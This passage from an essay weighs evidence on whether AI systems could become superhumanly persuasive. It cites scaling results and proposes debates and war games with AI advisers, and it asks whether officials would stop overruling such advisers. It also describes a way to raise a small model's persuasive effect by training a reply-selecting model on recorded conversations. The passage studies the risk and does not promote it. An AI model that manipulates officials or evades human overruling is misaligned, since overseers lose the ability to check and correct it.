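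There is also some evidence of diminishing returns. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase would add fewer than 10 points. They also mention theories that people have hard psychological limits on how far they can be persuaded. But changes in training made more difference than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, so a forecast based on computing power alone may miss most of the future improvement.

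An AI persuasive enough to overcome every obstacle would create a new one, because it would be a weapon for whoever controlled it. If it could persuade any cabinet to halt AI development, it could also persuade one to surrender territory. Foreign governments would want to block it, copy it or build a better one, and its own government might not want a halt that required giving it up. Supporters who rule out anything resembling mind control would also have to decide whether an adviser that nobody can resist is still offering arguments.

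### Evidence that could decide between the views

Researchers could test this by repeating the contest with debaters for each new generation of models, always limiting the AI to human speed and message length. At present, the limited AI only ties with coached debaters. If later models began to win under the same limits, their arguments would be getting better, not only longer. If they kept tying, the case for superhuman persuasion would rest on the volume of text, which helps less against an official who has months to read it and a staff to check it.

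Researchers could also ask people to give up £100 instead of £1, or a month's pay, and see how quickly the effect shrank as the stakes rose. Testing serving officials would be better still. Officers and diplomats could play rival governments in a war game lasting several weeks, some of them with an AI adviser that favoured a halt. This would show whether the AI's advice still persuaded players when other people argued against it. The game should hide the rival's conduct from the players, because uncertainty about what a rival is doing seems to be the problem that persuasive skill is least able to solve.

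Outside the laboratory, the most useful evidence would be how often officials overrule their AI advisers, and whether they do so less over time on questions they can't check. The comparison with human advisers would look right if ministers overruled a much more capable system about as often as they overrule their generals, and wrong if they almost never did, even when following its advice meant a serious loss. If a government gave up something valuable on an AI's advice, without a threat or payment to explain it, that would be stronger evidence that AI can escape these limits than any experiment with volunteers.

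Some of this research would be dangerous. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 recorded conversations to train a model that predicted which replies would change people's minds. Using it to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available AI from about 6 points to 9, making that AI as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The AI Security Institute now keeps most of its transcripts private, partly because others could use them this way. Records of what changes the minds of generals and ministers would be far more valuable to a hostile government than these transcripts.
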